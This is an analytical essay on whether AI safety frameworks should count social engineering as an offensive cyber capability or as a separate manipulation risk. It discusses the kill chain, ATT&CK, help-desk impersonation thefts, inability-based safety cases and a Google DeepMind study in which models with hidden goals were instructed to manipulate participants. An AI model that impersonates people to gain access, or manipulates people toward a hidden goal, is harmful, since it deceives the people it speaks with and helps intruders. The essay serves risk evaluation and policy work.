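# Whether persuasion belongs inside the offensive cyber capability category

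## Offensive cyber capability, persuasion and claims of inability

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems, or to help someone else do so. Large AI companies test new models for it, much as they test for help with biological or chemical weapons, because a sufficiently capable model could help people carry out serious attacks that they lack the skill to mount themselves. Evaluators typically check whether the model can find a flaw in a program and then write code that exploits it.

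An intruder doesn't always need a technical flaw, though. A convincing stranger can sometimes talk people into revealing their passwords or changing someone else's. Security specialists treat this as an ordinary part of an attack, and frameworks that describe the steps attackers take, such as the cyber kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK, include it. AI developers have not settled where it belongs. Some count this kind of deception under cyber, some put manipulation in a separate category, and some set no threshold for it. The classification matters because companies also use these categories to decide whether a model is safe to release, and an ability that falls between two categories may go untested.

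### The payroll database

Suppose an intruder wants to copy a company's payroll database, which holds every employee's salary and bank details. The company hasn't installed the manufacturer's fix for a serious flaw in its remote-access server, which staff connect to when they work from home. The intruder could exploit that flaw and get in without speaking to anyone. Or they could phone the IT help desk, pose as an employee who can't log in, and persuade whoever answers to reset the password.

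Whether the intruder takes the technical route through the server or the human route through the help desk, the result is initial access, the stage at which an attacker first gets into the target's systems. The intruder still has to find the database, get permission to read it and copy it out before anyone notices, and this can involve both routes. A reset password might open only a junior employee's account, so that the intruder then needs a software flaw to get any further. Or an intruder who came in through the server might find that the quickest way to get the data is to ask someone in payroll for it.

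An AI model could help with any of this or, working as an agent, do some of it alone. Stealing one company's payroll is a crime, but not the sort AI safety policies exist to prevent. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The payroll case is easier to think about, but an attack on a hospital group or an electricity operator could do that much harm, and the two ways in would be much the same.

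### Words for deceiving people

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money, as part of an attack. Official definitions vary in breadth, even within the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first definition in its *social engineering" entry is tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password, and the broadest also includes unauthorised access and fraud. The broader definition fits the payroll case better, because the caller wants the person on the help desk to do something, and that person may not know any secret worth revealing.

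Phishing is social engineering delivered electronically, by email, message or call, and spear phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen target. Most of the definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry focus on emails and fake websites, so including phone calls broadens the term a little. This seems justified because the deception works in much the same way in each medium.

Persuasion is much broader. It means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether honest or not. A doctor who gets a reluctant patient to take their tablets is persuading. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) bring together several attempts by researchers to distinguish the worrying kinds. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as an AI system changing what its users believe, which requires no falsehood. Park and colleagues define AI deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome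 other than the truth. Carroll and colleagues examine four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

The help-desk call is covert, intentional and harmful, so it looks like manipulation. But it fits the definition of AI persuasion poorly, because the person who answers the phone isn't a user of the AI system and may not know one is involved.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all use "harmful manipulation" as the name of a risk category. The category covers the distortion of beliefs or behaviour at a harmful scale. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers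 to assess four risks in every case, and it lists cyber offence and harmful manipulation separately among them.

Persuasion and offensive cyber capability overlap only in part. A password-reset call is social engineering, but it only convinces one person, for a few minutes, that the caller is a colleague, and it doesn't change anyone's politics. An influence campaign may change the opinions of a great many people without anyone breaking into anything. Both draw on some of the same skills, such as writing in a trustworthy voice and adjusting to the listener, but it is an open question how far ability at one predicts ability at the other.

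Some cases fall between hacking and manipulation. Someone who talks an accounts clerk into paying a false invoice has committed fraud by social engineering, perhaps without touching the company's computers. Someone who sends individually tailored messages to the staff of every bank in a country, aiming to break in and steal, is working at the scale of an influence campaign. A scheme with separate categories for hacking and manipulation still has to classify these cases.

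### What a category decides

A developer framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. These policies rely mostly on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company requires more safeguards.

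Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the level at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow such a path. It runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model has come, and sets alert thresholds that should go off before the model reaches the level. A model that reaches it needs tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. Those might include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities.

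Google sets separate capability levels for cyber and for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the cyber level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. It reaches the manipulation level, which Google labels exploratory, when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result.

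Suppose a model is excellent at persuading help desk staff over the phone but mediocre with software. If the company counts social engineering as cyber, its cyber evaluators need a test of deception, and a high score moves the model towards the cyber threshold. If the company counts it as manipulation, the evaluators will look for large, systematic changes in belief and might barely detect the model's skill at obtaining password resets.

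The choice matters even more at OpenAI. The company has three tiers of cyber capability, ranging from help that anyone could find in public sources to attacks on hardened targets without human involvement. It has no such tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and argues that measures such as monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing the model beforehand. Classifying persuasion as a cyber capability would therefore give the work to evaluators before launch, rather than mainly to the people who watch for misuse afterwards.

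The consequences of crossing a capability threshold became clear in 2026. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's older and more demanding policy, the company may not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

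OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more firmly. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

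A model meets that Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Read literally, the wording about strategies could include persuading help-desk staff. But the evidence OpenAI published was all technical: an exploit-writing benchmark, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the categories may change.

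### Safety cases and the argument from inability

Thresholds define when a company should act, but they don't by themselves explain why a model below the threshold is safe. To explain that, developers have begun to borrow the safety case from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: an objective (say, keeping the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event below some figure), an argument that the developer has met it, evidence for the argument, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the safety case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

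A developer framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer must not only show that a model stayed under every threshold in the framework, but also justify the thresholds by explaining why a system that stays under them is safe enough to deploy. This added requirement matters a good deal for hacking and manipulation.

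The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model can't do the harm. This category, inability, comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts arguments for safety into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may simply not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch that the diamond is secure (deference). Unlike the other three, inability needs no safeguards, so a model that is safe through inability would be safe even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction.

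Nobody can test this directly by letting a model loose on real victims, so the argument goes through substitutes. For the payroll company it would run roughly like this:

1. A red team, a group of specialists playing the attacker, lists the strategies by which the model, or someone using it, could get the database.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails the task could not carry out the strategy.
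3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after further training on examples of how to do them.
4. That training is good enough to bring out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at thinking up strategies as the model and its real users would be.

Clymer and colleagues concede that the last step is hard to defend, because red teams will inevitably miss something. In the payroll case, a red team of software specialists might list the remote-access server and forget the telephone. The model could then fail every task they set and still be very useful to an intruder. One of the paper's own examples has a similar gap. The threat is that an AI system steals another model's weights, the strategy is unauthorised access to the laboratory's servers through the network,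 and the proxy task is spotting weaknesses in authentication, which leaves out phoning the help desk. The paper does say that its table of examples is illustrative and omits some threats, so this is hardly a mistake, but it suggests how easily people take "break in" to mean "break in by technical means".

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes this argument as implicit whenever developers use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template deals only with cyber risk, which it splits into combinations of an attacker, a means of harm and a target. It matches each combination to capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

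To keep the work manageable, the institute tests only the easiest combinations, reasoning that a model that can't do those very likely can't do harder ones. This requires knowing which route of attack is easiest, and evaluators can't tell from a list of software exercises whether breaking into the server would be easier than persuading help desk staff to give access.

Google's framework has a rule based on the same reasoning. Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of the capability levels, because it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. The rule draws a conclusion about the whole model from separate tests in each domain.

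Inability arguments also weaken as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate them as practical and potentially strong but poorly suited to very capable systems, and recommend a wide margin of safety between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. The AI Security Institute likewise expects confidence in them to fall as test results approach the threshold. OpenAI can no longer make a plain inability argument for Astra on the technical route, and its case for releasing the model rests on safeguards and the model's own restraint. Claims of inability still matter at that point, because a developer relying on safeguards has to show that neither users nor the model can get round them. A developer may also still want to argue inability directly for weaker models or for abilities other than hacking.

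Two questions remain open. The first is whether developers should count social engineering as part of offensive cyber capability, under a separate manipulation category, or outside capability thresholds altogether. The second is whether a company can claim that a model cannot cause serious harm by intrusion, through any route or mix of routes, because evaluators found in separate tests that it cannot hack and cannot manipulate people.

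## The case for counting social engineering as a cyber capability

The case for counting social engineering as a cyber capability is that an attack is a sequence of steps leading to one harm, some of which may require the attacker to deceive a person. A model that helps with the deception helps with the intrusion, just as a model that writes the exploit does. On this view, a developer that tests only for exploits misses part of the capability it set out to measure.

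In the payroll example, the company loses the same database, including employees' bank details, whether the intruder exploits the remote-access server or phones the help desk and talks someone into resetting a password. It would be strange to record help with the exploit as a cyber risk but help with the phone call as some other kind of risk, or as none.

Network defenders counted social engineering as part of a cyberattack well before anyone tested a language model for hacking. The cyber kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK both include it, and both were written by people with no stake in how AI companies would later sort their tests, so its inclusion carries some weight here.

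### The kill chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted the kill chain from US military doctrine on finding and striking targets. The military calls its process a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole thing. Hutchins et al. argue that intrusions work the same way, because the attacker has to get through every stage and a defender who stops one stage has stopped the attack. They were writing about patient, well-funded groups that steal military and commercial secrets over several years.

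Their chain has seven stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker picks targets and researches them, for example by collecting email addresses and social relationships from conference proceedings and mailing lists.
2. **Weaponization.** The attacker combines an exploit with a program that gives remote access, often inside an ordinary-looking PDF or Office document.
3. **Delivery.** The attacker gets this package to the target. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's incident team most often saw such groups use email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
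4. **Exploitation.** The attacker's code runs, usually by means of a flaw in an application or operating system.
5. **Installation.** The code installs a backdoor, so that the attacker can keep coming back.
6. **Command and control.** The victim's machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now operate it by hand.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker copies, alters or destroys data, or uses the machine to reach others.

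People are involved in an intrusion at three points. During reconnaissance, the attacker studies them along with the machines. Knowing who works with whom helps an attacker pass as a colleague, though it is little use for exploiting a server. Delivery often depends on someone opening an attachment, visiting a website or plugging in a USB stick. At the exploitation stage, Hutchins and colleagues note, an attacker can skip the software flaw and "more simply exploit the users themselves". People are also part of the defence, and the paper's table of countermeasures lists a "vigilant user" as the way to detect delivery.

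The remark about exploiting users matters most for classification because it treats deceiving a person and exploiting a program as two ways to complete the same stage. If that is right, a test that covers only exploiting programs can't show that a model is unable to complete the stage.

The paper's case study describes an attacker who used both together. In March 2009, Lockheed Martin's team caught three attempts by the same attacker. The first was an email to five people, apparently from a real employee of an aerospace institute. The attached PDF would have installed a backdoor through a flaw that Adobe had not yet fixed, while displaying a harmless document copied from the institute's website. A similar email arrived the next day. The third, almost three weeks later, carried a PowerPoint file and used a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. The defenders stopped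 it anyway, because the attacker had reused other parts of the operation, including the backdoor and an internet address.

All three attempts needed both an exploit and a deception. The flaw in Adobe's software was no use to the attacker until someone opened the file, and a file without an exploit would have done nothing. Someone testing an AI model on this attack could give it full marks for the exploit without learning whether it could have persuaded anyone to open the attachment. Hutchins and colleagues made a similar complaint about security companies that advertised protection against unknown flaws, calling this focus myopic because the exploit is only one part of a broader process.

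The kill chain fits some attacks better than others, though. Hutchins and colleagues treat the payload, meaning the package of malicious code, as essential to an intrusion. An intruder who gets a password by calling the help desk has no payload to weaponize and may never install a backdoor, because the password is already a way back in. Hutchins and colleagues were writing about espionage by email and acknowledged that intrusions might form a broader class. Their model therefore strongly supports counting phishing that carries malware as a cyber capability, but gives weaker support for counting a conversation in which someone hands over access.

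### ATT&CK

Attacks that involve no malware fit more easily into ATT&CK. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, compiles this catalogue from reports of real attacks and describes it as "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026). Its Enterprise section covers attacks on organisations' computers, networks and online services.

The catalogue has two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given moment, such as getting in, running code or staying hidden. A technique is a way of achieving it, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. An attacker can skip tactics or come back to them later, so their order is less fixed than that of the steps in Lockheed Martin's model. Entries typically name groups known to have used the technique and suggest ways to detect or prevent it. MITRE's *Updates*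 for October 2026 counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise section of the current version, version 20.

Human manipulation appears under at least five of the 15 tactics. One example is Phishing for Information (T1598), a Reconnaissance technique. MITRE's *Phishing for Information* (2020) distinguishes it from ordinary phishing because the attacker is trying to get data from the victim, often a password, rather than run malicious code.

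MITRE lists Phishing (T1566) under Initial Access and divides it into attachments, links, messages sent through outside services such as social media, and voice calls. *Spearphishing Voice* covers manipulating someone over the phone into providing access to systems. Initial Access also includes Exploit Public-Facing Application, the technique an intruder would use against the payroll company's server. MITRE therefore treats deceiving a person and exploiting software as alternative ways of getting in.

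The next tactic is Execution, which includes MITRE's *User Execution* technique (T1204), covering attacks that rely on a person to set off the malicious code. One of its sub-techniques, Malicious Link, typically follows a phishing email. A single deceptive email can thus count under two tactics, once for reaching the victim and once for the victim's click.

An intruder who has taken over one employee's account can use it to deceive that person's colleagues. MITRE has long classified this technique, Internal Spearphishing (T1534), under Lateral Movement, the tactic for spreading through a network. The deception happens well after initial access, so it is hard to treat social engineering as just a step before the hacking begins.

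In April 2026, MITRE split its large Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* for that month. It also created a technique named Social Engineering (T1684) under Stealth, and made Impersonation, previously a technique in its own right, a sub-technique of it (T1684.001). MITRE's description of the new technique helps explain the move. Attackers get people to take actions such as resetting a password or approving a payment "while minimizing technical indicators". When a help-desk worker resets a password for an attacker, the company's security software registers it as routine work.

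A single criminal group can appear in several of these places. MITRE lists Scattered Spider, which is known for this style of attack, under Phishing for Information for capturing one-time login codes, and under Impersonation for getting help-desk staff to reset passwords and login tokens and for posing as internal IT support on Microsoft Teams.

MITRE has also begun to account for AI in social engineering. Its Social Engineering entry mentions AI-enabled voice calls. Another technique covers preparing content for phishing and social engineering, including with AI tools. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces that technique in its own version of the catalogue. Someone who thinks an AI developer's cyber tests should cover deception can point out that the standard catalogue of cyberattacks already describes attackers using AI to deceive people.

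### The payroll attack in both frameworks

The table follows the payroll intruder through both frameworks. The second and third rows are alternatives.

| What the intruder does | Kill chain | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out who works at the company | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Exploits the flaw in the remote-access server | Exploitation | Initial Access: Exploit Public-Facing Application |
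| Phones the help desk as an employee and gets a password reset | Exploitation, with a person in place of a program | Initial Access: Phishing, by voice; Stealth: Impersonation |
| Logs in with the new password | No clear stage | Initial Access: Valid Accounts |
| Asks someone in payroll for the file, from the employee's account | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement: Internal Spearphishing |
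| Copies the database out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

A phone call is hard to place in ATT&CK because it could fit under several tactics. The group LAPSUS$ called a victim's help desk and persuaded the staff to reset a privileged account's credentials. MITRE lists this as an example of the voice form of Phishing for Information, under Reconnaissance, but lists what looks like the same conduct as an example of Impersonation, under Stealth. Initial Access seems a more natural place for a call whose whole purpose is to get in.

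Companies that investigate such calls tend to describe them as initial access. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (2025), by the login software company Okta, describes a group that Okta had tracked since August of that year. The callers posed as employees and asked IT help desks for password resets. They then registered their own device for multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many systems require on top of a password. Finally, they opened the payroll system and changed the employee's bank details. Okta labels the call as initial access and the device registration as persistence, both of which are ATT&CK tactics. *When Paychecks Become the Prize*, by the security company Binary Defense, uses the heading "Social Engineering as Initial Access" for the first step of a similar theft.

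*Anatomy of an Attack*, from Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team Unit 42, describes a similar case. The attacker impersonated staff to several help desks, including payroll and HR, and redirected three employees' wages. The client discovered the theft when employees complained that their pay hadn't arrived. Unit 42 found no sign that the attacker had spread further through the network or copied data out of it.

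These thieves got in by the same route as the intruder in the example, though they wanted the wages rather than the whole database. Neither Okta nor Unit 42 describes the attacker exploiting a software flaw or installing malware in the payroll theft.

The remedies suggest that the human and technical sides are hard to separate in practice. Okta advises companies to check callers' identities properly, but also to stop front-line help-desk workers from resetting passwords and to let only company-managed devices open sensitive applications. If a worker can't reset passwords, a caller can't get a reset by persuading them. If the caller does get a reset but the payroll system accepts only company laptops, they still can't reach the payroll data with the password alone. The damage a persuasive caller can do therefore depends on how the company has set up its software, which a separate test of persuasion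 would probably miss.

### AI companies that reason from the whole attack

Some AI companies already use this reasoning, at least in part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises developers in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to set out the sequence of steps an attacker must take, and recommends both Lockheed Martin's kill chain and ATT&CK for this. It also tells them to look for bottlenecks, the steps that most hold attackers back and where a model's help would make the most difference, and says these may occur at any stage of the chain.

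The Forum therefore lists social engineering among the areas that cyber evaluations test, alongside reconnaissance, writing malicious code, finding and exploiting flaws, using security tools and operating in networks. Evaluators can use simulations to test whether a model could persuade someone to download a malicious attachment or give away sensitive information. Meta's CyberSecEval 3 includes such a phishing test.

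Social engineering drops out, however, when the Forum turns to the evidence that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It offers five indicators, each asking whether a model does a task much better than other available resources:

- planning attacks, including gathering information on targets
- discovering previously unknown flaws
- developing complex malware
- gaining further privileges inside a system
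- carrying out an autonomous attack on a hardened target.

Skill at deception might show up in the last of these if testers let the model contact people. But a model could become extremely good at talking its way past help desks without changing any of the other four.

The Forum doesn't explain the omission. It derives the indicators from "existing bottlenecks to offensive cyberoperations", so it may have left out social engineering because it doesn't regard deception as a bottleneck. Criminals already have plenty of people who can write a plausible email or make a phone call, while people who can find unknown flaws are scarce. That would be a reasonable argument for leaving social engineering out of the indicators, but social engineering would still be part of cyber. The argument also rests on an estimate of what attackers currently lack, which could change if a model made thousands of convincing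 calls at once.

The Forum's report also reproduces its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026, and Meta's and Microsoft's both bring in deception.

Meta sets its thresholds by the harm a model could bring about and leaves the means fairly open. One of its three cyber outcomes, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws, is purely technical. Another is the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate network that follows best practice, such as one with every software fix installed and multi-factor authentication in use. The payroll intruder's way in through the server would not exist on such a network, but help desk staff might still have the power to reset someone's authentication. A convincing test of this outcome would therefore have to include the human route or explain why it is closed.

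Meta's remaining outcome is widespread economic damage through "scaled long form fraud and scams", presumably schemes in which the swindler builds trust over weeks or months. This goes further than the attack frameworks do, because Meta counts the damage as cyber even if nobody breaks into a computer.

Microsoft has four levels: low, medium, high and critical. A model reaches medium by helping a low-skilled attacker with "low-level spoofing, phishing, or social engineering attacks", partly automating tasks such as identifying targets and planning. The high level concerns highly disruptive or destructive attacks, and Microsoft's examples are finding unknown flaws and developing complex malware "or other tactics, techniques, and procedures". Security specialists usually use that last phrase for the kinds of behaviour ATT&CK catalogues, so deception could fall under it. But Microsoft names deception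 only at medium and calls it low-level there, which suggests that it had clumsy mass emails in mind more than a caller who can get an administrator's password reset.

Other members say less about social engineering. Amazon's threshold, for instance, is about discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. On a plain reading, a model that could use persuasion to gain access to any company in the country wouldn't reach that threshold.

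### Shared attacks and shared abilities

The main weakness in the argument is that MITRE compiles ATT&CK from what attackers do, and doesn't sort the entries by the skill they take. The catalogue also includes preparations such as acquiring servers and internet domains. Renting a server takes little more than a means of payment, yet it is listed alongside exploiting a browser. Phishing's inclusion therefore doesn't show that it draws on the same ability as exploiting a browser.

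Even a single MITRE entry can cover quite different skills. The examples under Impersonation include Scattered Spider's conversations with help-desk staff and NPPSPY, software that uses a misspelled label in a Windows settings database. Writing NPPSPY required knowing how Windows handles logins, whereas Scattered Spider's callers needed to sound like employees. MITRE has good reason to group them, because defenders want to know that attackers pass themselves off as something trustworthy, but someone designing a test of an AI model would want to keep them apart.

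A poor result on exploit exercises would be evidence that a model is also poor at phishing if both relied on one underlying ability, but it would be little evidence if they are separate abilities that happen to serve the same attacks. Widening the definition of cyber while keeping the same exercises could make readers more likely to misinterpret the results. A company might report that its model has low cyber capability, and readers would assume this included deceiving people by phone, which nobody had tested.

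The best reply is that capability thresholds are about harm, so the attack is the right unit. Picking a lock and persuading a neighbour to hand over the spare key take different skills, but either way the result is a burglary. Google's cyber threshold, for example, does not specify which skills the model's help must involve. The Forum finds that most companies' thresholds are variations on two ideas: a model that greatly helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out attacks by itself from beginning to end. A complete attack has to include getting in. If deceiving someone is the easiest way in, a company that leaves out deception is measuring a harder attack than a real intruder would choose.

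This reply seems right to me as far as definitions go, and it doesn't need the claim about a shared ability.

Developers can put exploitation and deception in one category because both lead to the same harm, and still test them separately because they may be different skills. A cyber rating would then draw on at least two sets of results, neither of which could replace the other.

That reply is too broad on its own, however, because renting a server is also a step in the attack, and no one wants a capability threshold for that. The Forum's idea of a bottleneck adds the missing condition, which is that a step deserves its own test if it holds attackers back and a model could make it much easier or cheaper. Renting a server doesn't meet this condition, and whether deception does depends on how often intruders get in by deceiving someone and how much an AI model adds to what a human caller can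 already do. In the thefts that Okta describes, the call was clearly the hard part, since most of what followed was ordinary use of a valid account.

Counting the techniques a model can help with would be a poor substitute for this judgement. Anthropic researchers have mapped real AI-assisted attacks onto ATT&CK, and Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, question whether the number of techniques an attacker uses, or their technical sophistication, is a good guide to the risk. Both doubts apply to social engineering, because a model that can help with several more techniques isn't necessarily much more dangerous, and a technically simple phone call can still do harm.

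Reasoning from the attack also limits how much persuasion belongs under cyber. Deceiving a help desk to get a password counts, and so does deceiving a colleague from a stolen account. An influence campaign does not, because it isn't a step towards an intrusion. Invoice fraud is a borderline case, though MITRE includes it by linking Impersonation to a technique named Financial Theft. Someone who befriends a stranger online and persuades them to hand over their savings has done serious harm, but has not intruded on a computer system. The kill chain therefore doesn't justify Meta's threshold for such long-form scams, though Meta may have other good reasons for it.

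A developer that accepts the argument would have to do more than mention phishing in its definition of cyber. Microsoft would need to make clear that a model could reach the high level by reliably getting help desks to reset administrators' passwords, if those resets enabled highly disruptive attacks. The Forum would need a sixth indicator, for deceiving people into giving access, unless it could show that attackers already do this so well that a model would add little.

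## The case for a separate manipulation category

If developers need separate tests for exploitation and deception, they may question whether the two belong in one category. The case for separating them is that deceiving people and breaking into systems are different abilities, which evaluators measure differently, and that they lead to different harms and need different defences.

Suppose someone uses a model to persuade millions of voters that officials rigged an election. The model has to hold a conversation and adapt to each listener, but it doesn't have to know anything about software. An evaluator can test an exploit by running it on a practice machine, but the most convincing way to test persuasion is to let the model talk to people and see whether they change their minds. The campaign damages public trust, and that damage may build up over months and can't be fixed with a software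 update.

The two kinds of test also suit evaluators with different expertise. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that covers the most advanced models, requires evaluation teams to know the field of the risk they are assessing. A relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field would count as evidence of that knowledge. An experienced exploit writer may not know how to run a fair experiment on political opinions.

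A developer with only a cyber category would also have no category for the influence campaign. Google, OpenAI and the EU code treat manipulation separately, and so do others. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) lists cyber offence and "persuasion and manipulation" as separate risk areas.

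### Google's two thresholds

Google added its manipulation threshold in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as a way to apply the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, has one critical level for cyber and one for harmful manipulation.

The cyber domain covers the risk of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". Google says a model reaches the critical level when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model's help, and Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

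The manipulation level covers systematic, substantial changes in beliefs and behaviour that could lead to severe harm. They must happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and in "identified" high-stakes contexts, presumably chosen by Google in advance. Google calls this level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still at an early stage, and warns that it may change the level substantially.

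The cyber level counts any kind of help that makes high-impact attacks sufficiently worse. The manipulation level is narrower because it covers only talking to people and requires a particular effect on them before harm is considered.

Google recommends the same protection, Security Level 2+, for the weights of a model at either level. It starts from the second level of a scheme by the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These might include background checks and an incident team on duty around the clock.

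Google's reasons for choosing that level differ between the two domains. A state might well want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but Google expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks stricter security would probably sacrifice too much innovation. It expects harm from manipulation to come more slowly, and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The framework contains no evidence for these judgements, but they seem plausible for influence campaigns, and they fit the claim that manipulation and hacking do different kinds of harm.

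### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a large study of manipulation by its model Gemini 3 Pro. The paper defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and treats deception as a special case. An intruder who phones the payroll company's help desk and pretends to be a locked-out employee clearly meets this definition, but that doesn't establish that the call comes near Google's threshold.

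The researchers ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the topic in one of three ways:

- About a third chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning them over to a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
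- Another third chatted with a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- The rest turned over cards that argued mostly for one side, with no AI involved.

Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it, one of which meant giving up or risking part of a bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

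| Subject | What participants judged | What they could do about it | Where the model had more effect than the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A national policy, such as reform of farm subsidies in India | Sign a petition; donate some of the bonus | Strengthening opinions, reversing opinions, petition signing |
| Finance | How to divide a sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser; invest some of the bonus | Strengthening opinions, reversing opinions, investing the bonus |
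| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | Ask to see a health adviser; swap some of the bonus for a trial supply | Reversing opinions, but only with instructions to manipulate |

The model did best in finance and worst in health. In the health studies, when the model had no instructions to manipulate, people who chatted with it were less likely than people who read the cards to become more convinced of a view it supported. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants did find it more repetitive on those topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from a focus group.

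To measure how often the model tried to manipulate people, the researchers also had another AI model search the public-policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Even so, the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people they swayed. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less success, though this doesn't show that they caused it, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

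These results are good evidence that manipulation needs its own tests, because neither hacking exercises nor counting manipulative phrases in a transcript could have produced them.

But the study also casts doubt on whether manipulation is a single ability that one category can capture. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, reports that success in one domain does not predict success in another. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. If a model's skill at recommending investments is a poor guide to its skill at recommending supplements, it is probably an even worse guide to its skill at getting a password reset.

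A help desk worker is in a very different position from these participants. People in the finance and health studies thought they were trying out an AI product, while an intruder on the phone succeeds only by passing for a colleague. The participants were free to choose either fund or either supplement, whereas the worker may have a procedure for checking callers and other people waiting. The cards are also a weak baseline for this purpose, because the relevant comparison for an AI caller is a practised human caller.

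The study used only text, so it did not cover a voice call to the help desk. Akbulut and colleagues also did not test the model as a tool for writing deceptive material that someone else would send, such as a phishing email that a criminal drafts with a model and sends from their own account. King says that Google DeepMind will next look at audio, video, images and models that act as agents. Tests with audio would be closer to the help-desk call, but they would still need a task in which the model has to impersonate someone.

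### Findings for the same model

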